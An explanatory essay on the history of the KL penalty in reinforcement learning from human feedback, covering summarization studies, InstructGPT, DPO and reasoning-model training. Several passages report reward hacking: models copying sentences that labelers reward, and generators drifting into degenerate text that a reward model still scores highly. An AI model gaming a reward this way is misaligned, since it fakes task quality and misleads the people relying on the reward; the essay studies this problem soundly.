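For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues compared starting from GPT-2 without any training on summaries with starting from GPT-2 after supervised training on human summaries. Each version was trained with 60,000 human feedback labels. The starting model is also the reference for the KL penalty, so changing one changes the other. They used two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR, which is a collection of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters.

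| Measure | TL;DR, from GPT-2 | TL;DR, from supervised model | CNN/Daily Mail, from GPT-2 | CNN/Daily Mail, from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Average of three ROUGE scores | 11.2 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 31.6 |
| Preferred by labelers | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |

Training from plain GPT-2 produced a model that mostly copied sentences from the input. The KL penalty did not prevent this, and the copied sentences were readable and usually true. Labelers preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time on TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues saw this preference as a warning. They suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was quick, and that the reward model had therefore learned a shortcut from people instead of from a word-matching formula.

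With the supervised start, the model paraphrased far more, but its summaries were much less accurate because it often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences. Readability was no longer the main difficulty, and the summaries' other faults now depended on the choice of starting model.

### Did the mixed loss lead to the penalty?

The citations suggest that the KL penalty came from KL control rather than from the mixed loss, although the two methods serve the same purpose and the mixed loss came first in summarization. Ziegler and colleagues say that they follow Jaques and colleagues in using a KL constraint, and cite both Sequence Tutor and a 2019 paper on dialogue with the same lead author. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, credit the dialogue paper for their penalty. Sequence Tutor had taken the idea from KL control.

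Both OpenAI papers also cite Paulus and colleagues for training on ROUGE and for finding that this can damage summaries, but neither mentions the mixed loss as a precedent for the KL penalty. The mixed loss may still have influenced them, since anyone who had read Paulus and colleagues knew about it. But Ziegler and colleagues used that paper to argue for replacing the metric with human judgement, and took their KL penalty from other work.

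The KL penalty also had a practical advantage, because it needs only a frozen model, while a mixed loss needs a human-written text for every training input. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries good enough for supervised training. For reinforcement learning they could use a larger set of 287,790 posts, minus about 5% held out, because the quality of the attached summaries no longer mattered.

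The mixed loss served the same purpose as the later KL penalty, but the penalty did not come from it. The fluency reward is more closely related to the penalty because it is one of the penalty's two terms.

### How far can a model drift before people object?

Stiennon and colleagues moved to larger models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and started from a supervised summariser. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time, and the difference between the reward model's scores for two summaries was the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. The penalty's weight was 0.05, so a further 20 nats of divergence lowers the reward by one point. The model gains from that much drift only if the reward model predicts that people would prefer the new summary to the old one at least 73% of the time.

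Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only supervised training.

To find the reward model's limits, the team trained several generators against an earlier version of it, each with a different penalty weight. With a strong penalty, human preference for the summaries rose as the generator moved away from its starting point. As the team weakened the penalty, preference levelled off and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

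Stiennon and colleagues printed samples from a model that had drifted 250 nats from the supervised model. In a summary of 48 tokens, the limit for the task, this is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times as probable as under the supervised model. One post says that someone left a password saved on a work computer, and that their replacement watches Netflix all day. The model's summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" In nearly every printed sample, someone "stubbornly" does something despite a reasonable compromise, with "negatively effecting" consequences and a plea for help at the end. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. Training on the reward model therefore preserved some of the content but not the readability, much as training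 on ROUGE did for Paulus and colleagues.

However, distance from the original model doesn't alone determine quality. A generator can also improve its score without any training by sampling N summaries and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score. This method's KL divergence from the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 6.6 nats for N = 2,048. At the same average reward, people found summaries chosen this way about as good as those from PPO, although PPO had moved further from the original model. Some of the drift in reinforcement learning evidently does no harm that labelers notice, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another.

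Stiennon and colleagues used the same selection method to compare rewards. When they chose the summary with the highest ROUGE score, human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they chose the one the reward model scored highest. This tests the metric without the complications of reinforcement learning. However, the comparison did not include a generator trained on ROUGE with a KL penalty, so it does not show how well the penalty would have kept ROUGE training from making summaries worse.

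They also checked how often several measures agree with a labeler about which of two summaries is better. The table covers pairs of CNN/Daily Mail summaries written by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time. The last two columns show how often each measure favors the longer summary and how often it favors the one that copies more of the article.

| Measure | Agrees with labeler | Picks the longer | Picks the one with more copying |
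|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 55.2% | 59.0% | 46.4% |
| Log-probability under the supervised model | 47.6% | 36.3% | 65.5% |
| Reward model | 66.5% | 64.7% | 51.7% |
| Another labeler | 66.9% | 62.4% | 49.6% |

Log-probability did slightly worse than guessing, even though the supervised model was given the article, an advantage most fluency rewards lack. It favoured copied text and short summaries, the latter as expected, since the total falls with every added word. This is further evidence against using likelihood as a reward by itself. Yet the same log-probability works well as one of the two terms in the KL penalty. The penalty only requires a measure that gives nonsense a very low value, and log-probability can do that even if it can't reliably pick the better of two decent summaries.

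The reward models also had weaknesses. The larger one scored an article's first three sentences higher in their original order than shuffled 75.5% of the time, so unlike ROUGE it was sensitive to order. But it scored a post's title higher than the same title repeated twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Without a penalty, a generator could have exploited this weakness.

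### The mixed loss comes back

In 2022 OpenAI added a supervised term to the method again. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow users' instructions and called the result InstructGPT. As in the two earlier papers, they used supervised training on human demonstrations, then a reward model, then PPO. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

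But the reward training lowered performance on several public benchmarks. Compared with GPT-3, the model did worse at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), at choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and at translating from French. The team called this an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing the PPO updates with updates that raise the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, a version they named PPO-ptx. Written as a single objective, the combination maximises

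$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[r(y) - b\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\Big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log q(z)\big]$$

The second part is a cross-entropy term like the one Paulus and colleagues used. Lewis and colleagues had also mixed two kinds of update when training their negotiation model. Paulus and colleagues applied the term to a human summary of the article the model was given, but Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general text unrelated to the user's request, so it doesn't show the model how to answer.

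This objective contains both directions of the KL divergence. The penalty measures KL(q‖p) on the model's answers, with the supervised model as p. The pretraining term penalises KL(p‖q), with the distribution of pretraining text as p, and so discourages the model from losing its ability to predict that text.

A stronger KL penalty would be a poor substitute for the second term, for two reasons that follow from the formula. First, the penalty averages over answers to the training prompts, and few of those prompts resemble the benchmarks. In the reward-model data, 2.6% of prompts involved answering questions from a given text and 1.9% involved extracting information. The prompts were also mostly in English, so a model could get much worse at French without changing the average much. Second, the penalty pulls the model towards the supervised model, so if supervised training had already weakened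 some ability, raising b would preserve that weakness.

The pretraining term seems to have done little for readability. Labelers also preferred the version without it to the GPT-3 baselines, and adding it did not lower their preference scores. It helped on the benchmarks. The mixed loss thus survived, but its purpose was now to protect general abilities, while the KL penalty and the reward model maintained the quality of the writing.

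### An automatic reward with a KL penalty

Human preference data is expensive, and some researchers kept using automatic rewards, now with a KL penalty. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) made this easier by introducing RL4LMs, an open-source library that lets researchers combine 16 metrics and rewards with four training algorithms on six language tasks.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, wanted summaries that make no claims the article doesn't support. Their reward came from a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. They started from a supervised summariser, which they called the anchor model, and kept the generator near it with a KL term credited to Sequence Tutor. With a weight α, the total reward for a summary is

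$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{article supports } y) - \alpha \log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first logarithm cannot exceed zero, which limits how much the model can gain from it. Raising the classifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the logarithm by 0.68. This gain offsets up to 6.1 nats of divergence at α = 0.1 and up to 2.7 nats at α = 0.2.

Roit and colleagues trained one model with each of these weights on XSum, a set of BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as the summaries. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model by answering yes or no to four questions. All figures except ROUGE-2 are percentages.

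| Measure | Supervised model | Stronger penalty (α = 0.2) | Weaker penalty (α = 0.1) | Original BBC sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 | – |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 20.0 | – |
| Comprehensible, human rating | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Supported, human rating | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 | 23.6 |
| Covers the important points, human rating | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
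| Concise, human rating | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 | 30.3 |

The stronger penalty did better on ROUGE, keeping nearly all of the supervised model's score, but the raters leaned toward the weaker penalty on all four questions, most clearly on support and conciseness. The weaker penalty had let the model move further from the supervised model, which was itself unreliable. The supervised model had learned from BBC sentences that often contain facts missing from the rest of the article, and the raters found only 23.6% of these sentences fully supported. A mixed loss would have kept training the generator to imitate those sentences.

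Almost all the text was comprehensible, whatever the penalty. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how much anchoring text needs to stay readable, but it does show that doubling the penalty weight produced no measurable gain in readability here. The two models also differ in sampling temperature, which was 1 with the weaker penalty and 0.3 with the stronger one. Roit and colleagues found that both penalty weight and temperature affect the balance between support and ROUGE, so differences between the models can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

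Under the weaker penalty, the classifier labeled 94.7% of the summaries as supported, while human raters judged 56.6% to be supported. Part of this gap comes from the strict instructions, which told raters to answer no for any slight deviation. The human score still rose by 29 points, so most of what the model learned from the classifier was real improvement. Using the classifier for reinforcement learning also worked better than using it to filter the training data. When the team removed unsupported examples and trained with cross-entropy on the remaining 60%, the human score for support reached only 31.3%.

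### The penalty without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, keeps the KL penalty's optimum and drops the reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains, it takes the formula for that optimum, q*, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = b\log\frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)} + b\log Z$$

Stiennon and colleagues had trained their reward model on the difference between the scores of a preferred text and a rejected one. In that difference b log Z cancels, because it is the same for both texts. Writing the preferred text as y₊ and the rejected one as y₋, and putting the generator q in place of q*, gives a loss that needs no separate reward model:

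$$-\log\sigma\Big(b\log\frac{q(y_+)}{p(y_+)} - b\log\frac{q(y_-)}{p(y_-)}\Big)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. The reference model p and the weight b are both still there. But training now uses a fixed set of pairs, usually written by people or by another model, and the generator doesn't sample anything. The loss compares q with p only on those texts. In this respect DPO resembles the cross-entropy half of a mixed loss, which also never examines what the model writes by itself.

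### Reasoning models divide over the penalty

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the KL penalty as typical in 2026 for training on human preferences, and gives errors in the reward model as the reason. Practice varies more for reasoning models, where the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right.

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, has no KL term in its objective. It scores answers in groups, as GRPO does, but trains only on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, since the others give no signal. The one restraint in the formula is clipping, inherited from PPO. For each token it computes

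$$\rho = \frac{q_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{q_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

where q_old is the version of the model that wrote the current batch of answers. Once the probability of a token in a good answer has risen past a set ratio, the token stops contributing to the update.

Clipping limits how far the model moves from its own recent version, but not how far it drifts from the starting model over many batches. If the limit is a 20% increase per batch, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach 0.012 after one batch and 0.38 after twenty. The model then writes something the starting model would seldom have written, even though no batch broke the limit. A KL penalty against a fixed reference would penalize the total drift from that reference.

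*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL term. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the argument that models naturally move away from their starting point when they learn long chains of reasoning, so penalizing that movement would work against the purpose of training. The second reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty also applies much less here. Their reward model could become unreliable on unfamiliar text, but a program that compares a final answer with the correct one works equally well however strange the reasoning before it.

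*Scaling Up RL* keeps the KL penalty. During much longer training than usual, the model's entropy collapsed, so it stopped trying new solutions. Other remedies, including DAPO's techniques and a change in sampling temperature, slowed the collapse, but a KL penalty was stronger and more stable. The paper also cites the penalty's protection against drift and against overfitting to misleading rewards.

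As training went on, the KL penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and restarted the optimiser, much as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero.

Resetting the reference weakens the KL penalty. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, the first optimum is proportional to p(y)e^(r(y)/b). This becomes the new reference, so the second is proportional to p(y)e^(2r(y)/b), and after k rounds the exponent is kr(y)/b. This is equivalent to training once with a penalty k times weaker. In the invented example with a million good sentences and one string of fragments, a penalty of 0.02 kept the fragments to a negligible share of the output. After six complete rounds they would make up 92% of it. Real training stops well short of each optimum, so the effect is smaller,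 but if the reference is updated regularly, the penalty doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from the original reference to increase its reward.

Other researchers have kept the penalty in some form. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes REINFORCE++, which subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, and a method from the Kimi team that adds a KL penalty to a simple form of REINFORCE. (The survey also prints a KL term in DAPO's objective, which DAPO's own formula lacks.)

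As a compromise, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies the penalty on each token by a power of the old model's certainty at that point. If certainty runs from 0 to 1 and the power is 2, a certainty of 0.9 leaves 81% of the penalty in place and a certainty of 0.3 leaves 9%. The new model can then explore where the old one was unsure, but stays close to it where it was confident. This worked better than the ordinary penalty in experiments on adding numbers of different lengths. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't help when the old model is confidently wrong. The addition results also don't show whether the method works for prose.

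Readability plays little part in this disagreement. Removing the penalty is meant to let the model change more freely, while keeping it is meant to maintain entropy, stabilize training and guard against misleading rewards. R1-Zero was trained with a weak KL penalty and still mixed languages, so having a penalty does not guarantee readable reasoning. DeepSeek addressed the problem with a cold start and a language-consistency reward, which more closely resemble the methods of 2016 and 2017 than the KL penalty that succeeded them.
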